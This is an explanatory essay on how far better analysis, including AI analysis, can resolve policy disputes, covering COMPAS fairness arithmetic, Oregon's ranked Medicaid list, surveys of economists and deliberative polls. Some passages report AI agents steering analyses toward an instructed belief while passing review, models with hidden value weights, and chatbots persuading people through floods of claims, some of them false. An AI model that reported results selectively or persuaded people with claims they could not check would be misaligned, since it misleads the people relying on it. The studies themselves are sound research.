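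Douglas has objected that an estimate of uncertainty can also be wrong, and that deciding the error is too small to matter is a moral judgement. Betz's answer was to weaken the claim further. That probably works for any single statement, but each weakening makes the advice less useful. "Dioxin might harm people at low doses" is nearly certain but gives a regulator almost no information. Complete advice, by contrast, can be too long to read. Three readings of the slides, two assumptions about a safe dose and three standards of statistical significance would give 18 sets of results, and a minister with ten minutes will read one or two of them. Whoever chooses which ones the minister reads has some influence over the decision, even if every sentence in the report is true.

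### When AI does the analysis

AI agents now make many of these analytical choices themselves. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents the same survey data and asked whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. The agents' instructions differed only in a short paragraph stating a pro- or anti-immigration belief. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents with the pro-immigration paragraph tended to report that immigration increases support for welfare, while those with the anti-immigration paragraph tended to report that immigration reduces it. The gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same data.

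The two sets of agents got nearly identical results in the first round, but their results then diverged. When early models showed a small negative effect, one anti-immigration agent took it as evidence, while a pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and adjusted for them. Both steps are defensible. Across this question and three others, 86% of the reports passed an AI review for major errors, and most human reviewers approved 31 of a sample of 40. A council that checked only the finished report would usually have found nothing wrong.

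*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) found a weaker effect of belief alone. In nearly 5,000 runs on three datasets, telling agents that a hypothesis was plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference. Agents openly encouraged to look for support backed the hypothesis much more often than the most sceptical agents, by 34 to 66 percentage points. The two studies probably differ partly because Miao's agents each had 100 results to choose from. In both, the researchers gave the agents their leaning, so the experiments show how far instructions can move a respectable analysis but not which way an ordinary model would lean.

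The same technology makes Betz's approach more practical. Each analysis by Miao's agents took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so a ministry could run a thousand for less than $2,000 and publish the whole spread of results. Miao and colleagues propose a measure of how extreme a reported finding is within such a spread. When they applied it to the human teams' study of immigration, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5%. The spread may still be incomplete, because researchers can only vary assumptions that someone has noticed. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes a set of AI analyses in which about a third of 1,120 recorded choices fell outside the researchers' fixed list of categories, and one choice missing from the list changed the conclusion.

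A model asked for a recommendation also has to weigh outcomes against each other. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) had GPT-4o mini, a small, older OpenAI model, score economic policies from 0 to 100 while varying their predicted effects. High unemployment lowered the score by about 16 points, while high growth raised it by only 3. Four other models, tested on one of the policies, also responded most to unemployment. Chupilkin calls this a left-of-centre leaning. However, the size of the weights partly reflects the study's design, because the growth forecasts differed by only 1.5 percentage points and a bigger difference might have changed the score more.

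Nobody would defend some of these hidden weights in public. *Utility Engineering* (2025) estimated from GPT-4o's choices between pairs of outcomes that the model valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones. Newer models may have different weights, but a model that recommends the clinic over the flood wall has still used some ratio of lives to years, even if nobody asked what it was. Better models are not necessarily more neutral. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which assessed language models for use by the Dutch government, found that a model's bias was largely independent of its quality.

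### Risk scores for bail

The best-known dispute about values in a public algorithm concerns COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Courts can use such scores when deciding whether to release someone on bail before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of black and white defendants with that rating went on to reoffend.

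Both sides were right about the numbers. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that the two results come from the same arithmetic. Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 1,000 people each. In the first group, 50% will reoffend if released, and in the second, 20% will. In both groups, the tool flags 70% of the people who will reoffend, and 70% of its flags are correct.

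| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Rightly flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 30% | 7.5% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, as Northpointe wanted. But a person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to receive one in the first group as in the second, which is the kind of gap ProPublica objected to. Chouldechova's general formula is:

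FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool flags people as likely to reoffend, and two groups reoffend at different rates. If the same share of flags is right in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in both, then it has to wrongly flag a different share of non-reoffenders in each group. In the data that ProPublica used, from Broward County in Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

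A court could equalise the rates of wrongful flags, but the tool would then either miss more reoffenders in the first group or be right less often in the second. To cut the first group's rate to 7.5% while keeping 70% of flags right, the tool could flag only 125 people in that group, and it would catch about 88 of the 500 reoffenders instead of 350. Alternatively, the court could let the second group's rate rise to 30% by flagging another 180 people who would not reoffend. Only 37% of that group's flags would then be right.

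Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. Their three conditions are that each score means the same in every group, that reoffenders have the same average score in every group, and that non-reoffenders do too. No method can meet all three unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. The proof also applies to human judges, so replacing the program with a wise magistrate would not remove the conflict, though it might make it harder to see.

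The cutoff for a high-risk rating raises the evacuation problem again. Chouldechova cites estimates that failing to identify a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Under the threshold rule, a court that accepted the lower figure would detain people whose risk was above 28%, and one that accepted 15 would detain those above about 6%. Such estimates depend on how much the public should care about a burglary compared with a month in jail for an innocent person.

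### What a better predictor would change

Greater capability would reduce the conflict over fairness. Suppose a new tool caught 90% of reoffenders in both groups, and 90% of its flags were correct. It would wrongly flag 10% of the non-reoffenders in the first group and 2.5% of those in the second. The first group's rate would still be four times as high, but the gap would shrink from 22.5 percentage points to 7.5, and far fewer people would suffer from it. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that even approximate fairness on all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal reoffending rates. With perfect prediction, the tool would wrongly flag no one in either group, which would end the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe.

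What the tool predicted would also matter. Kleinberg and colleagues define reoffending as a future arrest, which is not the same as a future crime. If the police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will be arrested more often for the same behaviour, and a perfect predictor of arrests would reproduce the difference. Someone who thinks the state should detain equal shares of both groups would object to a tool that flagged 50% of one and 20% of the other, even if every flag was right.

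The court would also have to decide whether to detain people for crimes they might commit. One view is that preventive detention resembles quarantine, which protects others by confining people who have done nothing wrong. Another is that the state owes people the chance to choose differently, and may lock them up only for what they have already done. A more accurate forecast makes the first view more attractive, because fewer people would be detained by mistake, but it doesn't answer the second view's objection to detaining people before they have acted.

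A capable machine might find alternatives to either detaining someone or releasing him without support. It could predict that he will reoffend if simply released, but not if he also gets drug treatment and a place to live. The public would then have to decide how much to spend on that support. It would also have to decide how serious a predicted crime must be to justify detention, since a perfect tool would predict shoplifting as reliably as murder.

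## What happened when Oregon let a formula rank medical treatments?

In 1989 the American state of Oregon set out to compare nearly every treatment in medicine, and it began by using a formula to rank them.

The project grew out of a budget cut. In 1987 Oregon's legislature stopped covering organ transplants under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which the states and the federal government fund jointly. Later that year Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, needed a bone marrow transplant. His family tried to raise $100,000 to pay for it, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991), but he died in December.

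John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor who was also president of the state senate, wanted a better way to make cuts. As Bodenheimer (1997) explains in *The Oregon Health Plan*, Kitzhaber saw that a legislature short of money could insure fewer people, pay doctors less or cover fewer treatments. He thought insuring fewer people was the worst option, and he believed that low pay already led many doctors to refuse Medicaid patients. He therefore favored covering fewer treatments, and hoped that a ranked list would make the state give up the least useful ones first. The 1989 law created a Health Services Commission of 11 people, five of them doctors, to rank treatments by importance. The legislature would draw a line across the list where the money ran out, but it could not change the order.

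### The formula

The commission ranked pairs of a condition and a treatment, such as appendicitis and surgery. DiPrete and Coffman describe the process in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*. Coffman was on the commission's staff, and DiPrete worked on the wider health plan as a policy analyst and administrator. Published studies covered too few treatments, so hundreds of specialists estimated what would happen to patients with and without each one. The cost data came from hospitals, doctors and insurance claims.

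The commission also needed to know how bad each condition was. It held 12 public hearings and about 50 focus groups, and it paid for a telephone survey of 1,001 residents. The survey asked people to score 29 problems, such as needing a wheelchair or having trouble sleeping, from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health). Analysts turned the answers into a quality-of-life scale on which 0 is death and 1 is full health. They could then count benefits in quality-adjusted years, where one year in full health equals two years at 0.5. The formula was:

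cost per quality-adjusted year = C / ((Q1 − Q0) × Y)

C is the cost of the treatment, and Y is the number of years its effects last. Q1 and Q0 are the patient's expected quality of life with and without the treatment, meaning the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. Treatments with a lower cost per year ranked higher on the list. Baker (1999), in *Cost-Effectiveness Articles*, gives the result for appendicitis surgery as $122.

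Dividing cost by benefit in this way can give very different treatments the same rank. Suppose a dental cap costs $60 and raises a patient's quality of life by 0.1 for five years. It adds half a quality-adjusted year, so a full year costs $120. Suppose an operation for a burst appendix costs $4,800 and gives someone who would otherwise die 40 years in full health. That also comes to $120 a year. If the dentist cuts the price to $50, the cap ranks above the operation. The arithmetic is correct, because $4,800 pays for one operation or 80 caps, and either adds 40 quality-adjusted years.

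The list that Oregonians saw in May 1990 ranked dental caps close to surgery for appendicitis and for ectopic pregnancy, a dangerous condition in which the embryo grows outside the womb (Baron and Ubel, 2001, *The desire to revise a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*). Treatment for teeth pushed out of line by thumb-sucking ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious diseases. DiPrete and Coffman report that the list conflicted with the judgement of every commissioner, including those who weren't doctors. The commission dropped it without sending it to the legislature.

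Ranking surgery next to dental caps would not by itself have denied anyone an operation. If the state could afford every treatment that cost less than $1,000 per quality-adjusted year, it would fund both. (England's health service accepts treatments that cost tens of thousands of pounds per quality-adjusted year.) Surgery would go unfunded only if the money ran out between the two. The commissioners objected to the order itself, which they had to defend as a ranking of importance.

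### What replaced it

The commission started again by ranking 17 broad categories of treatment. Treatments that prevent death and bring full recovery came first, followed by maternity care and then by treatments that prevent death without full recovery. Comfort care for the dying came seventh and infertility services fifteenth. The last category held treatments that do little or nothing for quality of life. Cost and effectiveness now mainly affected the order within a category, and the commissioners then moved individual items "by hand" where the result still looked wrong. The Oregon Health Services Commission's *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991) acknowledges that these judgements moved some items far from the rest of their category.

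The new ranking was meant to reflect public values, but the people at the community meetings were not typical of the public. According to Bodenheimer, two-thirds of them worked in health care and only 5% were on Medicaid. The finished list had 709 items, with bacterial pneumonia ranked first. In 1991 the legislature set the funding cutoff at item 587.

Oregon needed federal permission to run Medicaid this way, and in 1992 the George H. W. Bush administration refused it. Federal lawyers thought the method conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act, because the ranking used a survey of the general public that might have reflected prejudice against disabled people. Bodenheimer calls the grounds "somewhat questionable", and some Oregonians suspected that Bush did not want to approve rationing in an election year.

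The worry was reasonable, given the survey's results. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1992) reports that needing a walker or wheelchair lowered a person's quality-of-life score by 0.373. Each year of life saved for someone who will use a wheelchair afterwards therefore counts as 0.627, less than two-thirds as much as a year for someone who will recover fully. An earlier California survey, which asked about a broader group of walking problems in a different way, put the loss at 0.060. With that number, the two lives count almost equally, but a treatment that lets someone walk again counts for very little. On a single scale, life in a wheelchair cannot count as equal to any other if regaining the ability to walk counts as a large benefit.

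The commission reluctantly removed the survey results. DiPrete and Coffman say that, with most measures of health outcomes now off limits, the commissioners relied more on their collective judgement, which brought back much of what the public had told them. Bodenheimer notes that 85% of items kept nearly the same rank even though the method was entirely different. This is only weak evidence that the ranking rested on facts any sensible method would pick up, because the same commissioners made the final decisions both times.

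The Clinton administration approved the plan in March 1993, and it began in February 1994. Over its first three years, it added more than 100,000 people to Medicaid. Complaints about the list became rare, partly because the plan refused very little. Treatments below the line made up only about 10% of costs, and most patients belonged to health plans whose medical directors could pay for those treatments anyway. One health plan approved a $75,000 course of chemotherapy and a bone marrow transplant for a nine-year-old with a brain tumour, although the treatment was unproven and below the line.

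### Bad data, missing values or bad questions?

People who studied the first list disagreed about why it failed, and their explanations have different implications for a more capable analyst.

Some blamed the data. The physician David Eddy found errors in the costs and imprecise descriptions of the health states, according to a letter in the medical journal JAMA, *Cost Containment in Oregon*. The telephone survey also had faults. Interviewers described a patient who was stuck in a nursing home, was in bed or in a wheelchair someone else controlled, needed help to eat and sometimes lost consciousness, then described the same patient without the loss of consciousness. The analysts took the difference between the two scores as the harm of losing consciousness. The patient was already so badly off that the difference was only 0.114. Stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea, which people scored without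 any other health problems, came to 0.370, which taken literally made an upset stomach more than three times as bad as seizures, blackouts or coma.

Of the respondents, 38% gave some logically inconsistent answers. For example, some scored an everyday problem below the state they had called the worst. However, more than half the weights that the Office of Technology Assessment could compare were within 20% of California's, so the survey had some value.

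A far more capable analyst would have avoided most of this. It could have estimated costs and outcomes for finer groups of patients, and it could have noticed contradictory answers during the call and asked again. These changes might have been enough to rank the surgery above the caps. If the true benefit of a cap in the invented example were 0.01 instead of 0.1, a quality-adjusted year from caps would cost $1,200, ten times the cost of one from the operation.

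But discounting future benefits, a standard improvement, would have had the opposite effect. Baker points out that Oregon did not do this, though many economists would have. At a rate of 5%, the 40 years from the operation count as about 17, at $280 each. The benefit of a cap comes sooner, so its cost per year rises only to $139, and the cap ranks above the operation. Whether to discount is partly a value judgement, as the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus showed, and a better analyst could not settle it by collecting more data.

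David Hadorn, a physician who advised the commission, thought the method was the problem. His paper *Oregon priority setting process* quotes the usual argument for dividing cost by benefit, which is that it produces the most health for a given budget. But people also feel an urge to save someone who is in danger of dying, even when the same money would do more good spread across many people with smaller problems. Ethicists call this the rule of rescue. If Hadorn was right, perfect data would still have produced a list that people rejected.

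A formula can include the rule of rescue if analysts ask people to choose between saving lives and curing a condition, rather than to rate the condition alone. Baron and Ubel describe someone who rates a condition as halfway between death and good health, which gives it a quality of 0.5 and makes curing 100 people worth as much as saving 50 lives. Yet the same person might rather save 25 lives than cure the 100. To match that choice, the formula must give the condition a quality of at least 0.75, so that curing it counts for less. A machine could ask every resident such questions and build the answers into the ranking.

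Someone would still have to decide whether the state should follow the rule. According to Perry and Hotze's history, *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services* (2011), Kitzhaber responded to Coby Howard's death by arguing that thousands of poor Oregonians lacked even basic care, rather than by championing transplants. Those people were in danger too, but newspapers didn't name them. The commission later gave rescue a lower priority. In 2006 it replaced the 17 categories with nine and gave each a weight, which it multiplied by scores for suffering, effectiveness and other factors. Maternity care got 100 and prevention 95, but treatment for fatal conditions came sixth, with 40. The commission used cost only to break ties. If the legislature kept funding at the same level, though, almost exactly the same treatments would stay uncovered, so the commission could downgrade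 rescue without denying it to many people.

Baron and Ubel suspected that the way people give their opinions creates part of the conflict. They asked 70 online volunteers to rate the good done by 16 treatments, taking cost into account, and then showed each volunteer a priority list built from those ratings. Forty-seven wanted to change their list. They tended to move up treatments that were expensive or did a great deal of good, even though the list showed the costs. Baron and Ubel attribute this to the prominence effect, in which people comparing options attend mostly to the most striking feature, here the benefit to each patient. The tendency was weak, with an average correlation of 0.11 between a treatment's cost and a wish to move it up, so it probably accounts for only part of Oregon's trouble.

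They also thought that rating scales exaggerate small problems. In an earlier study, people had scored life with a lump on the hand that ached about once a month at 92 out of 100. That makes the lump 8% as bad as death, so curing 13 lumps would be worth more than saving a life, which few people would accept. When volunteers first had to say whether a treatment did more or less than half as much good as preventing a death, they were less inclined to revise their lists afterwards.

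These experiments offer a way to test Hadorn's explanation. An analyst could show people that the price of one operation would also pay for 80 dental caps, and ask whether they would still rank the operation first. Anyone who had overlooked the cost might accept the original ranking. Those who understood the trade and still chose the operation would be expressing a value that the formula had left out. A capable machine could do this with a whole population, which would have cleared up much of Oregon's confusion between mistakes and convictions. But when someone's ratings and choices still conflicted, the machine would need a reason to treat one of them as the person's real view.

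Eddy argued that a surprising result is not enough to show that the method failed, because people who already know what order the treatments should go in don't need the analysis. The commissioners had tested the formula against their own sense of what mattered, and where the two disagreed, they trusted their own sense. They might have been right about appendicitis but wrong about less familiar cases, where nobody has a strong intuition to check the ranking against. A better analyst could have explained each surprising ranking, so that the commissioners knew what they were rejecting.

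### The end of the funding line

The list was supposed to let Oregon drop treatments from coverage instead of people, but the state could rarely do this because federal officials had to approve every change that reduced benefits. In 1997 the legislature tried to move the coverage line up seven places, and federal officials allowed three. They have not let it move up at all since 2012.

In 2022 federal officials told Oregon to phase the system out by 1 January 2027. The state at first said the list would move into its ordinary Medicaid plan. Emma Sandoe, the state's Medicaid director, asked whether that was possible in an exchange published as *Prioritized List Conversation Follow-Ups* (2025), and the federal agency said no. Oregon may use the list as guidance on whether a treatment is medically necessary, but it may no longer refuse a treatment because it ranks below the funding line. Medical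 necessity depends on whether a patient needs a treatment and whether the evidence supports it, while the funding line also reflected what else the money could buy.

Many of the people who worked with the list wanted to keep it. The Oregon Health Authority's *Benefit Update Project Workgroup Recommendations* (2025) records that six members of a state working group voted to continue it if possible, two voted against and three abstained. The two opponents came from a disability rights group and a legal aid organisation. According to The Lund Report, other critics say that a list favouring the most common conditions discriminates against people with rare diseases.

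Kitzhaber, by then a former governor, fought a bill to remove the list from state law. In *John Kitzhaber Is Still Fighting for His Oregon Health Plan* (Willamette Week, 2026), he said that no other state decides its benefits through such a public and accountable process, and that without the list officials would have more power to shape benefits out of public view. The bill died in February 2026, but the federal deadline remained, and the state said it would make the changes without a new law.

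The 2026 list has 641 lines, and the state funds 470 of them. Under the draft plan in Wilson's *Notice of Intent* (2026), everything now covered will stay covered, and the state will add treatments from the unfunded lines that count as medically necessary. The Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Health Plan (OHP) Benefit Update Project* gives treatment for tension headaches and for fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain, as examples of the new coverage. Wilson cites an estimate that the additions will raise the state's payments to health plans by 0.7%.

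Oregon is losing the funding line just as it has to make large cuts. Governor Tina Kotek asked 18 advisers how to close a gap in the Medicaid budget without taking away people's insurance, and told them to look at administrative savings, benefits and doctors' pay. They met in private for six months. KLCC's *Oregon eyes $421 million in Medicaid cuts* (2026) reports that in July 2026 they gave her more than 40 options for closing the $421 million gap, but could not agree on which to choose.

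## How much political disagreement would better analysis remove?

Oregon's advisers may have failed to agree on Medicaid cuts because they expected different results from the same cut, or because they expected the same results but disagreed about who should lose out. A very capable analyst could do a lot to correct mistaken expectations but much less to settle who should lose out, so how much it would help politics depends on which of the two causes more disagreement.

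### Friedman's guess

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), the American economist Milton Friedman guessed that disinterested citizens in the Western world disagreed about economic policy mostly because they predicted different consequences. He thought that progress in economics could in principle remove those differences, and that differences in basic values, "about which men can ultimately only fight", mattered less.

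Friedman's main example was the minimum wage. He argued that nearly everyone wanted workers to earn a living wage. Supporters of a legal minimum predicted that it would reduce poverty by raising pay, while opponents predicted that it would increase poverty by putting people out of work. Friedman thought most of the argument would end if economists could establish who was right. He said much the same about tariffs, trade unions and even socialism, where he thought much depended on how far large-scale production lowers costs.

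The word "disinterested" excludes much of politics. A café owner and a waiter may agree about every effect of a higher minimum wage and still vote differently, because the owner would have to pay it. Friedman also acknowledged that people who agreed on the economic effects might differ over the political or social ones. He stressed that his claim was itself factual, so evidence could refute it.

### Asking the economists

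Economists are useful to test because they know the evidence and still argue about policy. *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* (Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba, 1998) reports a 1996 survey of specialists at 40 leading American research universities. The respondents were 65 labour economists, who study jobs and wages, and 69 public economists, who study taxes and government spending. They rated proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly favour) and estimated relevant quantities, such as how much a higher minimum wage would reduce teenage employment. They also answered four questions about values, including whether efficiency matters more than equality.

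At least three-quarters of the economists took the same side on only one of the 13 proposals, a 25-cent rise in the petrol tax. Ratings of a typical proposal were about as spread out as if they had been distributed evenly along the scale.

Fuchs and his colleagues then measured how strongly the economists' policy views correlated with their values and with their economic estimates. Ignoring direction, correlations run from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. The median correlation between values and policy views was 0.53 for labour economists and 0.35 for public economists. Between economic estimates and policy views, it was only 0.18 and 0.13. Counting only the estimates that should matter in theory barely raised these figures, to 0.19 and 0.15.

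The figures behind the medians differ widely between proposals. The table shows how much of the variation in support Fuchs and colleagues could explain using only the economists' values, and using only the relevant estimates.

| Proposal | Values alone | Estimates alone |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage | 51% | 3% |
| Raise welfare payments to poor families (labour economists) | 47% | 4% |
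| End affirmative action | 28% | 20% |
| Expand tax-favoured retirement accounts | 19% | 18% |
| Fund schools from state instead of local taxes | 11% | 24% |

Friedman's own example, the minimum wage, goes against his view. Labour economists' support for a higher minimum wage was almost unrelated to how many teenagers they thought it would put out of work. Another survey from 1996 did find that those who expected bigger job losses were less supportive, but it didn't account for their values. School funding fits his view much better, because economists who thought state funding would raise test scores tended to favour it, whatever their politics.

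The survey may also overstate the importance of values. An economist may say she puts efficiency ahead of equality because she believes that high taxes greatly discourage work, rather than because she cares little about equality. Her stated value would then be partly a belief about facts. Fuchs and colleagues were not persuaded that this explained their results, but found it hard to devise a test that would settle the matter.

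A survey of labour and public economists asked how much the government should redistribute income, and then how much it should do so if redistribution cost the economy nothing. Average support was about 12 points higher on the second question among labour economists and 16 points higher among public economists. This suggests that some of the reluctance to redistribute came from a belief about its cost, which evidence could change. Respondents also interpreted some of the survey's factual questions differently, which would weaken any link between their estimates and their opinions.

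*On Policy, Fact Experts Ignore Facts*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, took the survey results at face value and concluded that values determine most policy opinions almost entirely. The economist Bryan Caplan suggested in reply that learning facts may change people's values, which would fit Dewey's account of how people revise their ends. A survey taken at one moment can't rule out Caplan's suggestion, because it doesn't show how people came to hold their values.

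A later study is more hopeful. In *Views among Economists*, Gordon and Dahl (2013) examined 80 statements that the University of Chicago's business school had put to a panel of economists from seven top departments. Only 6% of responses opposed the consensus, and 32 of the statements drew no opposing responses. The panel agreed most where economists had already published a lot of research. The most divisive statement was that fracking for natural gas would significantly boost American exports of goods, a topic with little research and no obvious partisan split.

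Gordon and Dahl defined consensus generously. They counted a statement as having consensus when 41% of the panel were uncertain and everyone else who gave a view disagreed with it. Many of their statements also asked what a policy would do, whereas Fuchs and colleagues asked whether the government should adopt it. Both studies can therefore be right, since research may produce agreement about a policy's effects without agreement about whether to adopt it. However, Gordon and Dahl also looked separately at the statements most likely to divide people who worry about inequality from people who trust markets, and they found no liberal and conservative camps there either. This supports Friedman, at least among academics who have read the same research.

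### Explaining taxes to the public

Most voters have not read that research, so explaining it might change more minds among them. Stantcheva (2021), in *Understanding Tax Policy*, tested this by showing short videos to large samples of Americans. One group saw how income tax can reduce inequality. Another saw how high taxes can discourage work and encourage people to hide income. A third saw both explanations, followed by a set of scales weighing the benefits against the costs.

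People who saw the video about economic costs became more likely to think that taxing high incomes hurts the economy, but their support for progressive taxes did not change significantly. The video about inequality raised support by about 23% of the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Seeing both videos raised it by about 18% of the gap.

The video described the economic costs as possibilities and gave no estimate of their size. A precise and trusted forecast might have had more effect, so people may not be ignoring these costs. The inequality video gave figures on who earns what, but it also argued that a dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, which is close to a value judgement. Stantcheva's results don't show whether the figures or the argument changed people's minds.

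She also estimated what explains the gap between the parties on income tax. Beliefs about economic effects, including whether tax cuts for the rich eventually benefit everyone, accounted for about 15% of it. Trust in government accounted for 23%. Views on how serious inequality is and on whether high earners are entitled to keep their income accounted for 21% each. Most of the rest was unexplained.

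If these figures are taken literally, settling every dispute about economic effects would close about 15% of the gap. Evidence about how well the government spends money might also affect the part that comes from trust, which would bring the total to 38%. But these are only correlations, and Stantcheva warns that people may adopt their party's position first and find reasons for it afterwards. In that case, correcting the reasons might change very little.

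### Giving people time and information

Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, give people much more analysis than a two-minute video does. Organisers recruit a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing papers. The participants spend a day or more discussing the issues in small groups and questioning experts, and they answer the same survey before and after.

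In September 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters to a hotel near Dallas for a long weekend. Some opinions changed a great deal. Among Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying to live there legally fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving government savings bonds to newborn children fell from 62% to 21%. About a year later, participants also voted differently from a control group. Fishkin's team attributed this to greater political engagement, and it doesn't show that the new policy opinions lasted.

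These polls also don't show how much of the change came from information. The participants also met people they would normally only have heard about, and spent days in a setting that rewarded listening. (AI systems can now moderate some of these discussions, which could make such events cheaper.) In an earlier poll in New Haven, Connecticut, residents discussed expanding the local airport, which they had been arguing about for years, and sharing tax revenue between towns, which few had thought about. Discussion changed their views on tax revenue much more than on the airport. This suggests that deliberation, and perhaps better analysis too, has the most influence before people have taken sides.

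Some psychologists have feared that analysis could even drive people further apart. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and three colleagues gave 1,111 Americans invented results from a trial of a skin cream. Of 298 patients who used the cream, 223 got better, as did 107 of the 128 who did not use it. The recovery rate was lower with the cream (75%) than without it (84%), but the cream looks successful to anyone who notices only that 223 is the largest number. People who were good with numbers were more likely to notice the lower rate.

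Kahan's team then presented the same numbers as results from cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. This time, people did better when the right answer suited their politics. The advantage was 45 percentage points among the most numerate and 25 among the least numerate. Kahan's explanation was that people use their skill with numbers to defend their own side. If so, giving everyone a brilliant analyst might worsen polarisation.

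In 2021 a Swedish team led by Emil Persson tried to replicate the study and did not find that numerate people were more biased. In 2023 Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no link between numerical ability and political bias in a large, representative sample of Americans. People do tend to favour conclusions that suit their side, but it now looks doubtful that skill with numbers makes this worse.

### What AI persuasion changes

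AI can already change political opinions. In experiments around recent elections, chatbots moved supporters of Donald Trump almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and moved opposition voters in Canada and Poland by up to ten points, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). Their most common tactic was to be polite and offer evidence. David Rand, a senior author on the studies, said this counts against the idea that partisans ignore inconvenient facts.

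AI now persuades people better than the best human persuaders researchers have tested. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with people who included world champion debaters in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. In text conversations, they moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points out of 100, while AI moved it by 12.9.

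The AI's main advantage was the number of claims it made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Listeners were also poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that a persuader had lied was almost uncorrelated with the share of its claims that were false, and their feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with false claims as with true ones.

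People can change their opinions without becoming better informed. Someone who is better informed, rather than just feeling informed, should be able to predict what a policy would do or explain the best case against it. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), the Oxford researcher Felix Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. But a person who receives 37 claims in 15 minutes can't inspect many of them, even if all of them are true.

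The direction of the persuasion is another reason for caution. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. It pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions, whatever the evidence favoured.

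Eight weeks of hidden persuasion by a chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of only 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly. Chatbots can't force people into such conversations, so Velez and colleagues think earlier experiments probably exaggerated the danger to democracy. Tadepalli similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that the large effects found in experiments have not appeared in the real world.

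The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Another experiment, *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, found that conversations with AI could lower people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but could not raise it. This might be an improvement for people who are too sure of themselves. Fuchs and colleagues found that even economists are often overconfident. The economists gave ranges that they were 95% sure contained the true figure, but on a typical question, between a third and two-fifths of those ranges did not include their colleagues' average estimate.

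AI could still inform people. In Hackenburg's experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders. A council could ask such a model to explain both sides, then measure both what people had learned and whether they had changed their minds.

### Making the trade-off disappear

The best argument for optimism is that people often fight over a trade-off because they can't have both things, and a more capable machine might find a way for them to have both. If it designed a flood wall at half the price, the town might be able to afford the clinic too, and the council would not have to choose between lives and years. The councillors would disagree about values as much as before, but the disagreement would no longer affect this decision.

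A scientific discovery can make even a deep moral conflict matter less. In 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on stem cells from human embryos, because obtaining the cells destroyed the embryo. Supporters of the research hoped it would cure terrible diseases. In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka reprogrammed skin cells from mice to behave much like embryonic stem cells, and a year later they did the same with human cells. People who opposed destroying embryos could now support much of the research. Scientists still had reasons to study embryonic cells, so the dispute did not end, but much less depended on it.

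Solar power is a harder test, because its effects reach almost everyone. For decades, cleaner electricity usually cost more. Then the price of solar panels fell by roughly 90% in the 2010s, and in much of the world new solar and wind farms became cheaper than new coal plants. People who care little about the climate now have a reason to build them. Texas, whose leaders have fought federal climate rules in court, produces more wind power than any other American state.

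Cheap solar panels also started a new argument about who pays for the grid. Suppose 100 homes share $60,000 a year in costs for power lines, or $600 each, through a charge on the electricity they buy. If 20 of them install panels and stop contributing, the other 80 must pay $750 each. Many of those 80 may be tenants, or families who can't afford panels. But if the panels save the power company $12,000 a year on new lines, the 80 homes still pay $600 each.

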